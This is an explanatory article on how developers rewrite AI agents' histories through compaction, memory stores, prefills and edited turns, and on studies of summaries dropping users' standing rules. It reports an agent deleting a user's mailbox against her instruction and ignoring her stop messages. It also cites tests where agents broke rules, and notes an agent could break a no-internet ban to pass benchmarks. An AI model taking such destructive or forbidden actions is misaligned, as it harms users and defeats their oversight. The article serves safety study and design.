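# Authorized rewriting of an AI agent's history: summaries, memory stores, prefilled messages and edited turns

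## An agent's history and who may rewrite it

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The model can take an action, such as reading a file or sending an email, see the result, and choose the next action. It keeps nothing from one step to the next, so all its information about the task so far comes from a text that the program supplies at every step. This text is the agent's history, an ordered record of messages, tool calls and results.

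Developers often change an agent's history, mostly for ordinary reasons. They shorten it when it grows too long, let the agent revise its notes, and sometimes write messages that appear under the agent's name. They are entitled to do this, but it leaves the agent with a history partly written by someone else, which it must use to decide what to believe and whom to obey.

### How a model receives its past

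Programs send requests to a commercial language model and receive replies through an interface (an API). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls each such request "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives a sample conversation in which the user writes "Hello, Claude", the assistant's reply is "Hello!", and the user then asks for a description of language models. The second request has to contain all three messages because the model has no trace of the first request. The developer typed the "Hello!" in the sample by hand, and the guide notes that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude".

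Both companies also offer to store the conversation for the developer. OpenAI can keep it under a lasting identifier, and Anthropic is testing message threads, which expire five minutes after the last request. The developer then doesn't have to resend old messages, but the model still processes the whole conversation again each time. OpenAI therefore charges for all the earlier input in a chain of responses, even when the developer sends only the newest message.

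Every entry in a history carries a role. System messages hold instructions from the operator, the company or person who builds a product on the model and controls what the model receives. User messages come from whoever is talking to the product. Assistant messages hold the model's replies and its requests to use a tool, and tool messages hold what the tool returned, such as the text of a file. (Formats vary a little: Anthropic's places tool results inside user messages, as a separate type of block.)

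A message's role affects how much authority its text has. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, defines a principal as a party whose instructions the model should give weight to. The principals are Anthropic, operators and users. Tool results and shared documents count only as information, so an order inside an email the agent reads does not bind it. The same document says that operators usually speak through the system prompt but "could inject text into the conversation". A role label therefore shows where a program put the text, but it is weaker evidence of who wrote it, because the program that assembles the history also assigns the labels.

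### The context window

A model's context window is the limit on how much text it can read at once. Developers measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model processes. The largest Claude models take up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's lesson for general users, *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. The model's output and any reasoning it writes before answering also count toward the limit.

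An agent's context window fills mostly with tool output rather than what users type. If an average email takes 500 tokens, an agent that opens 2,000 emails uses a million tokens, not counting anything it writes.

Developers have reasons to cut a history down well before it reaches the limit. Each step resends the whole history, which costs money. Models also become less accurate and recall less as the token count grows, a decline that Anthropic's *Context windows* calls "context rot". Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a tool that clears old results, starting by default at 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the largest window. It removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent tool uses, and leaves a placeholder for each removed result so the model can see that something is missing. Google's *Manage application history* similarly advises developers to store the conversation in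 the application and select the relevant part for each call.

Who still has the original history depends on where it is shortened. When Anthropic's servers clear old results, the developer's program keeps the full history and the model reads a shorter version. When the developer's software replaces the history with a summary, the original survives only if someone saved it.

### Four kinds of permitted rewriting

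Compaction replaces older parts of a history with a shorter summary so that the agent can go on working. For example, if an agent has read fifty files for a report, its history before compaction holds the user's request, the text of every file and the agent's remarks on each. Afterwards it may hold a single message of two or three thousand tokens that lists the findings so far, the remaining steps and the user's formatting preferences. When compaction runs in the developer's software, the summary has the assistant role, and the user's request survives only in the summary's wording. The model then works from the summary, as Anthropic puts it, "as if it were the original conversation history". The compactor, meaning the model and prompt that write the summary, can use a different model from the agent's, such as a faster or cheaper one.

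A memory store is text outside the context window that an agent, or a program serving it, can read and revise. Suppose a user mentions on Tuesday that she likes short answers, and the agent writes this down. On Thursday the program puts the note at the top of a new conversation, which contains nothing else from Tuesday. With Anthropic's memory tool, the model requests a change to a file, and the developer's application makes the change in storage that the developer controls. The commands Anthropic lists include overwriting a file, replacing a phrase in it and deleting it. If the user decides a week later that she would like long answers, the agent can replace the phrase. The file then contains only the new preference, and the old one is lost unless the application keeps earlier versions.

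A prefill is text that a developer places at the start of the model's reply for the model to continue. Anthropic's guide illustrates it with a multiple-choice question on the Latin for "ant". The developer supplies "The answer is (" and the model adds one letter, C. The interface returns only that letter, and the developer's code joins it to the prefill so that the two look like a single answer. Developers have used prefills to force a fixed format or to skip a preamble. Anthropic's interface now accepts them only on Claude 4.5 and earlier models, and newer models return an error.

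An edited turn is an earlier message that someone has changed, inserted or removed. For example, if a customer pastes a card number into a chat with a shop's support agent, the operator might blank it out before the next request. A developer might also insert a couple of invented exchanges at the start to show the model what tone to take. Anthropic has called the model's half of such exchanges "synthetic assistant messages". Edited turns are still possible on the newer models that reject prefills. A prefill is the unfinished last message, while an edited turn can be anywhere before it. On several recent Claude models, though, editing an early message can invalidate the signed reasoning attached to later ones (covered in the section on signatures).

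### Authorship, authenticity, authorization and accuracy

Four questions about a passage in an agent's history are easy to confuse: who wrote it (authorship), whether it is unchanged since its author issued it (authenticity), whether the writer had permission to write it there (authorization), and whether its content is correct (accuracy).

In everyday English, "authentic" can describe a record's authorship, its freedom from alteration or its truth, but some specialists have tried to restrict the word. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, asks people who write internet standards not to use "authenticate" for proving that data is unchanged or that a fact is true, and proposes "verify" for both. Archivists use the word more broadly. *Archival Diplomatics of Digital Records* (Duranti, 2008) divides authenticity into identity and integrity, so the term covers both authorship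 and freedom from alteration. Shirey's narrower sense is more useful for an agent's history, because a message that an operator wrote under the agent's name can be unaltered even though the agent didn't write it.

An agent that files invoices for a company can illustrate how each property fails while the other three hold.

- Authorship: the operator's program inserts an assistant message, "The March invoices are in the Finance folder." They are, the operator may insert such messages, and nobody has altered this one since. The model whose name it bears did not write it.
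- Authenticity: the agent reports, as it should, that it moved 412 invoices on Monday, and a storage fault cuts off the words "on Monday". What remains is the agent's own wording and is true. It is no longer the sentence the agent issued.
- Authorization: a colleague with no right to edit the memory store adds a line under her own name about a supplier that bills on the fifth of each month. She did write it, the line is intact, and the supplier does bill on the fifth.
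- Accuracy: the agent writes in its progress report that every invoice has an order number, having overlooked six that lack one. The report is its own work, unaltered, in a place where it was supposed to write.

A compacted history is usually authorized, since the operator switched compaction on. Its authorship is less clear. A model wrote the summary, perhaps a different model from the one now reading it, and the user whose wishes it reports wrote none of it. The summary may misquote the user even if nobody has altered it since it was written. The operator's right to replace the transcript is not evidence that the replacement is correct, and much of what goes wrong in practice comes from treating it as evidence.

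### The mailbox example

A user asks an agent to tidy her mailbox and tells it, "do not delete anything until I confirm". She intends this as a standing constraint, one that holds for the rest of the session. The agent opens and sorts messages for hours until its history grows too long, then resumes from a rewritten history.

Something very similar happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that she ran on a Mac mini at home. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she recounted telling it to suggest what it would archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that this had worked for weeks in a test inbox. The real inbox was much larger and triggered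 compaction, during which, Yue wrote, the agent "lost my original instruction". It began deleting mail. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer.

The evidence for the cause is Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the case as something that "reportedly" happened. The sources also disagree on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but according to the database entry it attempted to delete emails. Compaction plausibly explains the first deletions. It explains less well why the agent continued after Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, because those messages were too new for a summary to have dropped them. Perhaps the program did not pass them to the model while a series of commands was running, but this is a guess.

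In the simplified example, each kind of rewriting could do something different to the user's instruction:

- Compaction: the summary reads "User wants the mailbox tidied; 1,900 old newsletters found" and omits the request for confirmation.
- Revision of a memory store: a later note, "user wants old newsletters gone", overwrites the note "ask before deleting".
- Prefill: the program opens the agent's next reply with "Since you have confirmed, I will now delete", and the model carries on from there.
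- Edited turn: the user's message now reads "do not delete anything from this year until I confirm".

These cases can arise without anyone intending harm. A compactor instructed to be brief may drop a sentence, and a developer may write a prefill to skip pleasantries without thinking about confirmations. The same four methods can also protect the instruction. For instance, a summary can quote it word for word, and an edited turn can restore it after an earlier summary has dropped it.

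If a summary omits a user's instruction, the agent that resumes from it can't tell from the text that the instruction was ever given, however carefully it rereads. The user can still scroll up in her chat app and see the instruction.

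## Compaction, or replacing a transcript with a summary

Compaction happens between two steps of an agent's loop. Products differ in who writes the summary, which messages are exempt from compaction and who can read the summary. These differences affect whether a user's rule, such as the one about the mailbox, is still in the agent's context at its next step.

### One compaction, step by step

Compaction usually starts when the token count reaches a set threshold. Anthropic's *Compaction*, which describes the company's threshold version as of May 2026, gives a default of 150,000 input tokens and a minimum of 50,000. Other software sets the threshold as a share of the context window. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* gives 90% for that company's agent, and UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the same figure for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. The threshold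 is 80% in *Building an internal agent*, an engineer's account of a part-time project. People and programs can also request compaction directly. Docker's users type /compact, and OpenAI lets developers end a request with an item that triggers compaction. A token threshold doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, so compaction tends to happen in the middle of a task, as Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) point out in *Beyond Compaction*.

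The program then sends the compactor the history, followed by instructions for writing the summary. If the request also offers tools, the model occasionally calls one instead of writing, and the developer gets back an empty summary. Compaction can also interrupt a tool call before its result arrives. Anthropic's SDK, a code library that developers use in their own programs, deletes such a call before summarizing. Anthropic expects the model to make the call again afterwards if it still needs to.

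Next, the program swaps in the summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a newer, on-demand version. The developer requests a summary and puts it at the start of the message list, in place of the messages it covers. In the threshold version, the developer adds the response to the list as usual, and the server ignores everything before the summary.

Compaction can leave some messages unchanged. On-demand compaction can keep the last few turns word for word. The threshold version can do this too if the developer's program pauses after the summary and puts the turns back. Anthropic's sample code for this keeps three messages, which are the previous exchange and the user's newest message. Inspect keeps all system messages and the input messages that set the task, however old they are.

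At its next step, the model reads the summary, then any turns the program kept, then anything new. On-demand compaction can also run in the background while the agent keeps working. The summary then leaves out turns added while it was being written, so the program has to keep those turns in the history after the summary.

### Summaries of summaries

One round of compaction amounts to this update:

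$$H' = S(H_{\text{old}}) + H_{\text{recent}} + \text{new turns}$$

Here $S$ is the compactor, $H_{\text{old}}$ is the part of the history it summarizes, and $H_{\text{recent}}$ is the part the program copies unchanged, which may be empty. The plus signs mean "followed by".

A long task needs several rounds. By the second one, the history starts with the first summary, so the compactor summarizes its own earlier output along with the messages that have piled up since. If $A$ is the first stretch of the conversation and $B$ the second, the new summary is

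$$S(S(A) + B)$$

and a third round gives $S(S(S(A) + B) + C)$. Anything the user wrote in $A$ now has to survive three summaries. Once a round drops a sentence, later rounds can't restore it from the history, because the compactor reads $S(A)$ and no longer reads $A$. Errors can persist in the same way, and Semenov and Dorofeev note that the compacted text alone isn't enough to detect them.

In the earlier example of 2,000 emails at 500 tokens each, an agent that compacts at 150,000 tokens and writes summaries of about 3,000 tokens would go through six compactions. If each round had a 95% chance of keeping a particular sentence, independently of the others, the sentence would survive all six about 74% of the time. Real rounds are not independent, though. A sentence in a short summary is easier to notice than one among 150,000 tokens of email, so the first round is probably the riskiest.

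A program could avoid the nesting by keeping the first summary unchanged and adding a second one after it. Each message would then go through the compactor once, but the summaries would slowly fill the context window. Inspect may do something like this, since its later rounds detect an existing summary and summarize only "from that point forward", but UK AISI doesn't say whether the old summary goes back into the compactor. In the server-side versions from Anthropic and OpenAI, the latest summary replaces everything before it, including earlier summaries.

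### What the compactor is told to keep

The threshold version of Anthropic's compaction has a short default prompt. It describes the summary's purpose as continuity, so that the model can make progress on the task later, and instructs the model: "Write down anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It doesn't mention the user's constraints, approvals or preferences.

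The default prompt in Anthropic's SDK is older and much longer. It has five headings: task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and context to preserve. Under the first, the compactor must include any "clarifications or constraints" the user specified. The last covers the user's preferences and "Any promises made to the user". Anthropic marks this whole feature as deprecated in the SDK's code and directs developers to the threshold version on its servers. Going by the prompts of May 2026, a developer who follows that advice and changes nothing else loses the explicit instructions to include constraints and promises.

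The shorter prompt may still work well, since a capable model could easily decide that a ban on deleting things is "helpful" to write down. But both prompts are mainly about continuing the work, and a prohibition is neither a finding nor a next step, so it has no obvious place in the summary unless the prompt specifies one.

Developers can write their own summary prompt, which on Anthropic's servers replaces the default. The company's sample reads "Focus on preserving code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions." A developer who copies that line loses even the default's general request for anything helpful. Inspect's approach is safer because it adds extra instructions to the default prompt and replaces the whole prompt only if the developer chooses. Anthropic recommends a custom prompt "when the default summary drops something a later turn needs". If the summary drops a standing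 constraint, the developer may not find out until the agent breaks it.

### The main designs compared

| Design | Who decides when | Who writes the summary | What can stay word for word | Who can read the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on demand | The developer | Claude, on Anthropic's server | Recent turns | The developer |
| Anthropic, threshold | The server, at a token count the developer sets | The same model that runs the agent | Recent turns, if the program puts them back | The developer |
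| OpenAI | The server at a token count, or the developer | A model on OpenAI's server | Some items from the old history | Only OpenAI, apart from items left in plain text |
| Developer's own summarizer | The developer | Any model the developer picks | Whatever the program copies | The developer |
| Clearing of old tool results | The server, at a token count the developer sets | Nobody, as there is no summary | All user and assistant text, and the newest tool results | The developer |

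The last design, introduced in the previous section, deletes tool results without paraphrasing them. By default, the model can still see the tool call behind each deleted result. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing. If the agent has a memory tool, it receives a warning before the clearing and can save what it needs. Because the method leaves users' messages intact, it can't misquote them, but it also can't shorten a conversation that is long because people typed a lot. According to indepth.dev's *context assembly strategies*, most production systems combine two or three methods, for example by cutting tool results first and then summarizing older turns.

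Semenov and Dorofeev propose a more elaborate kind of deletion. Their agent labels each stretch of its history as it works, marking it as exploration or action. When space runs short, a fixed program that doesn't use a model removes the oldest action stretches first, since their effects (such as an edited file) still exist outside the history. The program never removes a user's message. If it can't free enough space without doing so, it reports the problem. In their test, one session completed 89 tasks over 80 million tokens, with no measurable loss of accuracy compared with running each task separately. That result comes from a single session, and the method depends on the agent labelling its work correctly. The method also still involves some paraphrase, because the agent writes a short description when it finishes exploring, and this can be all that remains of that stretch.

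### Which user messages survive unchanged

*feat: context compaction*, an early change to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, made it ask for a summary and then start a clean conversation containing that summary and all previous user messages in their original wording. People who have since described the code say it now keeps only recent user messages, up to about 20,000 tokens. If so, a message setting a rule at the start of a long session is among the first to be dropped.

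OpenAI's general interface may do something similar. It can keep some items from the old history next to the compacted one, and a sample result from OpenAI still includes the user's plain-text request for a landing page for a dog petting cafe. OpenAI doesn't promise to keep every user message this way. By contrast, Anthropic's SDK keeps none of the user's exact words unless the compactor quotes them.

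Anthropic's server-side options select messages by age, and the first version of Codex selected them by author. Selecting by author works better for standing constraints, since users often state their rules at the beginning. But long documents that users paste in then stay in the history permanently, and short replies can lose their meaning. If a user answered a question with "Yes, go ahead", the reply is kept word for word, but the question may survive only in the compactor's paraphrase.

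Coder, which makes tools for programmers, has a command that replaces the entire history with an existing message the user picks, such as the agent's plan, instead of a new summary. The message's wording is unchanged, but everything it leaves out disappears, including any rule the agent didn't repeat in it.

### Who writes the summary and who can read it

In Anthropic's threshold version, the model that runs the agent also writes the summary, and developers can't choose a different model. But it writes the summary under a different prompt and may prioritize different information than it would during the task.

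Other designs let a different model write the summary. UK AISI's sample code for Inspect uses a smaller model, GPT-5 mini. Anthropic's SDK also allows this, but its default prompt starts "You have been working on the task described above", which is false when a second model writes the summary. The agent that resumes then gets a summary written as though by the model that did the work.

The form of a summary doesn't reliably show who wrote it either. LiteLLM's *Claude Code* describes a proxy, a program that passes requests on to models from various companies. When a coding tool asks for Anthropic's kind of compaction, the proxy can call a separately configured model, put its summary in front of the conversation as a system message, and return the same type of compaction block that Anthropic would, though another company's model may have written the text.

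OpenAI's version gives the developer an encrypted item that the company calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". It carries forward "key prior state and reasoning", so it may preserve more than a short text could, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show to customers. The developer can't search it for the user's rule, so the best available check is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI's sample code does this by compacting a request to plan a trip to Kyoto and then asking which city the trip is to. A correct answer about the city is weak evidence that a prohibition also survived.

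OpenAI's compaction does preserve some information exactly. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, automatic compaction stores the tool's definition inside the encrypted item, where it survives repeated rounds of compaction. The server also restates the latest settings for output format and reasoning effort if the developer has changed them. OpenAI describes no equivalent for a user's standing constraints, which survive only if they appear in the summary or in a message the server retains.

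Anthropic's threshold version returns the summary as ordinary text. A developer can log it, compare it with the transcript, or have a program check that certain sentences are still there. Users see it only if the developer chooses to show it. A draft of the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, includes an optional field for an "unencrypted, user-displayable" summary. Under the draft, this text should faithfully represent what the agent retained, but a user who sees only the text can't confirm that it does.

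### The mailbox after one compaction

Suppose the user's first message is "Tidy my mailbox. File the receipts by year and clear out the old newsletters. Do not delete anything until I confirm." At 500 tokens an email, the agent reaches 150,000 tokens after opening about 300. The server then runs the short default prompt over the whole history, and the compactor returns this (invented) summary:

> The user wants her mailbox tidied, with receipts filed in one folder per year and old newsletters cleared out. I have opened about 300 messages and filed 84 receipts. A search by sender found 1,900 newsletters more than a year old, and I haven't deleted any yet. The mail tool accepts at most 100 messages per call. Mail from the user's accountant looks like a newsletter but isn't, so it should stay in the inbox. The next steps are to clear out the 1,900 newsletters in batches of 100, file the remaining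 receipts, and then send the user a list of what changed.

Every sentence in the summary is accurate, and the note about the accountant makes it look careful, but omitting the user's rule changes the meaning of two phrases. "None deleted so far" now looks like unfinished work, although the agent had deleted nothing because it was waiting for permission. "Clear out" meant preparing a list for her approval when it appeared next to the rule, but without the rule it most naturally means deleting. An agent that follows this summary in good faith will start deleting the first hundred newsletters.

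Keeping the last three messages would not have helped, because after 300 emails those are likely to be tool calls and mail. Keeping the user's first message, as Inspect does, would have given the model her rule along with the summary. The SDK's longer prompt would have given the compactor a place to record the rule. If the agent had replied "I'll check with you before deleting anything", that prompt might also have led the compactor to record the reply as a promise to the user. Clearing old tool results would have removed most of the 300 emails and kept her message and the agent's reply.

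## What summaries drop and what they change

Every sentence of the invented mailbox summary was accurate, but the summary left out the user's rule. In 2026 several research groups tested how often this happens and what agents do afterwards. Most of them studied omissions like this one. A summary can also change what it keeps, for example by recording an unfinished step as finished, but there is much less evidence on how common that is.

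Some omission is unavoidable. *KVMem* (2026), which describes a way to run agents with very long histories on a consumer graphics card, explains why. Compaction discards information, so two different histories can produce the same summary:

$$S(H_1) = S(H_2) \quad \text{although} \quad H_1 \neq H_2$$

Suppose that in $H_1$ the user asks the agent to get confirmation before deleting anything, and in $H_2$ the user never mentions it. If the compactor writes the same summary for both, the agent can't tell from the summary whether the user made the request. A longer summary lowers this risk but takes up space that compaction was meant to free. Eliminating the risk would require correctly predicting which details will matter later.

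### What agents do when the rule is missing

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured the effect on behavior. Each test session contains a rule in the ordinary conversation, where a compactor can drop it, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. In one task, the rule forbids email to anyone outside the company, and the later request is to send a contract draft to an outside lawyer. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, such as a recipient address at another company, so the result doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Chen ran nine tasks three times each on seven models from different developers.

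When the models could see the whole history, none broke a rule in any of the 189 sessions. After one compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of sessions. The rate was 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash, but 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Chen also ran sessions that never contained the rule, and in those the models took the forbidden action 47% of the time. The average rate after one compaction was therefore about two thirds of the rate without the rule.

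A separate model judged whether each summary still contained the rule. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 sessions where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. Some of these sessions included text that an attacker had planted to make the compactor drop the rule. When Chen used a majority vote of three judges on 81 sessions with ordinary compaction, the rates were nearly the same, at 0% of the 18 sessions with the rule in the summary and 40% of the 63 without it.

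The overall violation rate of 30% is roughly the product of two other rates. The rule was missing from 78% of summaries (63 of 81), and agents without it broke it 40% of the time, which gives 31%. A compactor that drops fewer rules would lower the 78%. The 40% depends on the agent and on how tempting the forbidden action is.

Missing rules could correlate with violations for other reasons, such as harder sessions producing worse summaries. Chen therefore edited the summaries directly, though only for GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary omitted it and 0% of the time when Chen restored it to the same summary. The rate was also 0% with an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens, so length alone didn't cause the violations.

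Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it, and ran 15 sessions for each pairing. The table shows the share of sessions in which the agent broke the rule.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test because it wrote good summaries. Given DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rule in about half of the sessions. Chen concludes that the compactor causes the failure, not the agent. The table supports the claim about the compactor better than the claim about the agent, since agents reading DeepSeek's summaries broke the rule in anywhere from 33% to 93% of sessions. If a developer uses a cheaper model as the compactor, testing the agent with its own summaries doesn't show how it will behave with the cheaper model's.

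Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules particular to an organization, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email. For general safety norms, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number, the rise was 6 points, because models often refuse those requests without any instruction. The mailbox rule is closer to the organizational rules, because deleting old newsletters is normally fine and only this user's instruction makes it wrong now.

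The 30% is partly a result of the tight word limit on Chen's compactor. When the limit was cut from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. But published software did no better than Chen's compactor. With the standard summarizer of LangMem, a memory library for agents, DeepSeek broke the rule in 19 of 20 sessions and GLM in 14 of 20. An option in Microsoft's AutoGen framework that keeps only recent messages removed the rule every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 sessions.

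### How many rules survive one compaction

How often a rule disappears varies so much between studies that no single rate is useful. *Lost in Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest figures. It studies side constraints, its term for standing constraints that aren't part of the user's task and have no use after the session. If a user asks the agent to email Sarah and adds "show me the draft before sending anything from now on", the email is the task and the addition is the side constraint. The addition covers every future message, and the agent could email Sarah without it.

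They sort constraints into five types by what each one restricts: the agent's actions, the information it may give out, how it reaches an answer, its choice between equally good answers, and the form of its output. They wrote three constraints of each type. They then built histories of about 100,000 tokens, 50 each from tool-using agent sessions, long research runs and chats with ChatGPT. They added one constraint to the first user message, ran a compactor, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether the constraint was still there.

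| Compactor | Agent sessions | Research runs | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes single words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
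| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a retention rate of 17%, which is the average of the 24 results. (The paper has also circulated as *Lost in Context Compaction*, with the same figure.) The average describes none of the compactors well. It includes two methods that could hardly have kept a rule from the first message, and the best compactor kept 98% of rules in one kind of history and 7% in another. Most of the models are also small, and the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, was tested on longer histories and in fewer trials than the others.

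The chat results may exaggerate the problem. Wang and colleagues assembled each long chat from about 128 separate conversations on related topics, so even a careful compactor could easily treat a rule from the first conversation as out of date. The research runs avoid this because each comes from a single session.

Wang and colleagues also tested behavior by asking a model to choose between two actions, one of which followed the rule. In the agent sessions, the model chose that action 46% of the time when the history contained no rule, and only 65% of the time when the rule was at the top of the full 100,000-token history, so much of the rule's effect was lost before any compaction. When the researchers compacted the history and then added the rule at the end, the model followed it at least 95% of the time. Chen's agents never broke a visible rule, but their histories were much shorter. For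 a long session, a summary with the rule restated next to it may therefore protect the user better than the full history.

Several other factors changed the odds:

- Compactors generally kept a rule more often when it appeared late in the history, close to the instructions for writing the summary. Agent sessions were an exception.
- Halving the history to 50,000 tokens improved retention for rules at the beginning and in the middle.
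- Calling the rule "an important constraint" raised retention for gpt-oss with Anthropic's prompt from 9% to 22%. Adding that it held for the rest of the session raised it only slightly further, to 24%.
- Repeating the rule helped, but with little further gain after about 30 repetitions.
- Rules about process survived least often with every compactor.

This is of little practical use to users. Few people would repeat an instruction 30 times, and the summary omitted most rules even when they were worded emphatically.

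*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer, 2026) tested how well language models compress the files of standing instructions that developers often write for coding agents. The researchers gave four models 20 sets of these files from public software projects and asked them to shorten the text but "keep every safety rule and procedural command verbatim". Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the four, kept 53% of the safety rules when it had to halve the text, 39% at a quarter of the original length and 24% at a tenth.

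In those results, the models failed to do exactly what the prompt asked. Part of the loss may come from the scoring, because the researchers cut each output off at the token limit before counting, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary counted as lost. Many products also keep system messages unchanged, so they would never send such files through a compactor. Chen tested this protection by putting the same rule in different places. Compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in a protected system message, but it increased them by 50 points when a user had stated the rule, 45 when it came from a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool result.

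Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable figure, which comes from real work, in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction in 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second judge from another developer. These users could have stated a rule at any point before the compaction, while the retention rates in the table from Wang and colleagues are for rules in the first message, which are hard for most compactors to retain.

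The 81% also combines kinds of constraint that survived at very different rates. Summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, which were the largest group, but 36% of instructions on how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent may touch. "Do not delete anything until I confirm" combines the last two kinds. So even in the most favorable study, a rule like the mailbox user's had more than a one in three chance of being lost at the next compaction.

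### The OpenClaw incident

Summer Yue said her emails were deleted because compaction had dropped her instruction to wait for approval. OpenClaw uses one of the two prompts in the table above. With that prompt, retention rates range from 0% to 98% depending on the model and the history, so they don't predict what happened in her case, but a lost instruction would not have been unusual. Wang and colleagues also found in an inbox experiment that violations rose from 0 in 100 runs without compaction to 30 in 100 with it.

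The measurements also fit her account that the agent had behaved well for weeks in a small test inbox, where the history may never have grown long enough to need compacting. Still, none of this confirms the cause. The summary her agent resumed from could show whether the instruction was missing.

### Repeated compaction

Salle and colleagues tracked whether summaries kept three rules through the many compactions of long sessions in ProgramBench, a test in which an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent must not copy the original into its submission, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules appear only once, in the first message. After each compaction, Claude Sonnet 5 judged which of them the new summary still stated. One of the researchers checked 110 summaries without seeing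 the model's verdicts and mostly agreed. Where they differed, the model had usually counted a rule as kept when the researcher thought it was gone, so the true losses are probably a little higher than the model's count.

The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average. If every later round also lost a third of whatever was left, the number of rules remaining after $n$ rounds would be

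$$R_n = 3 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^n$$

and after ten rounds that is $3 \times 0.017$, or about 0.05. The measured number is 1.07.

| Compaction | Rules still stated | Prediction if each round lost a third |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.08 | 2.00 |
| 10th | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 15th | 0.59 | 0.007 |
| 30th | 0.35 | 0.00002 |

Losses are therefore heaviest in the first round, which removes about 31% of the rules. The next nine rounds each remove about 7% of the remaining rules on average. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. In their test, 53% of safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. If every round had removed the same share as the first, 4% would have survived five.

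One explanation, already suggested for the mailbox, is that a rule is easier to notice in a short summary than in a long history. A mixture of good and bad compactors would also produce this curve. If one model's summaries dropped every rule immediately and another's never dropped any, the average would fall sharply in the first round and then stay level, even though neither model treated later rounds differently from the first.

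The models in this test did differ that much. Across all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's omitted 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51. Codex omitted all three rules in 80% of its summaries, while Opus never did. Codex and GPT-5.4 also compacted far more often, about 28 and 15 times per run at the lowest threshold, against about 5 for Opus. The later rows of the table therefore mostly describe the two models that omit the most rules, so some of the apparent decline comes from Opus leaving the sample rather than from further losses within a run.

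Both explanations suggest that developers should check the first summary. The mailbox calculation in the previous section assumed that each round keeps a sentence 95% of the time, but few tested compactors come close to that in the first round. The consequences also build up. In Chen's test, violations rose from 0% to 78% after four rounds of compaction.

### Why test scores hardly change

The same study by Salle and colleagues found that compaction did little harm to most task scores. They ran a coding agent on ProgramBench and two other long tests. In PaperBench the agent reproduces the results of a machine learning paper, and in PostTrainBench it has ten hours to improve a small language model. Raising the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens reduced GPT-5.4's compactions per run from more than 15 to about 2, but scores for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed about the same.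 GPT-5.4 showed no decline even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context window, was less robust. On PaperBench, it scored 0.38 when compaction started at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 when it started at 260,000 tokens or later. On ProgramBench, its score barely changed even though it lost almost all of the rules.

Scores can stay steady while rules disappear from the summary, because the scores measure the finished product. On ProgramBench, the score is the share of tests that the rebuilt program passes. To pass them, an agent can recover what it needs by rereading its own files, which compaction doesn't touch. The goal also stays in the summary, since the agent can't continue without it. A ban on using the internet exists only in the history, and the agent can pass the tests without remembering it. It might even pass more of them if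 it breaks the ban and downloads the original program.

Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly" because the goals are fixed, no user adds instructions during the task, and the agent's progress is saved on disk. In a mailbox session, the user may add or change rules at any time, and her instructions exist only in the conversation. A company that chose its compactor by benchmark scores alone could pick one that finishes every task but drops most of its users' rules.

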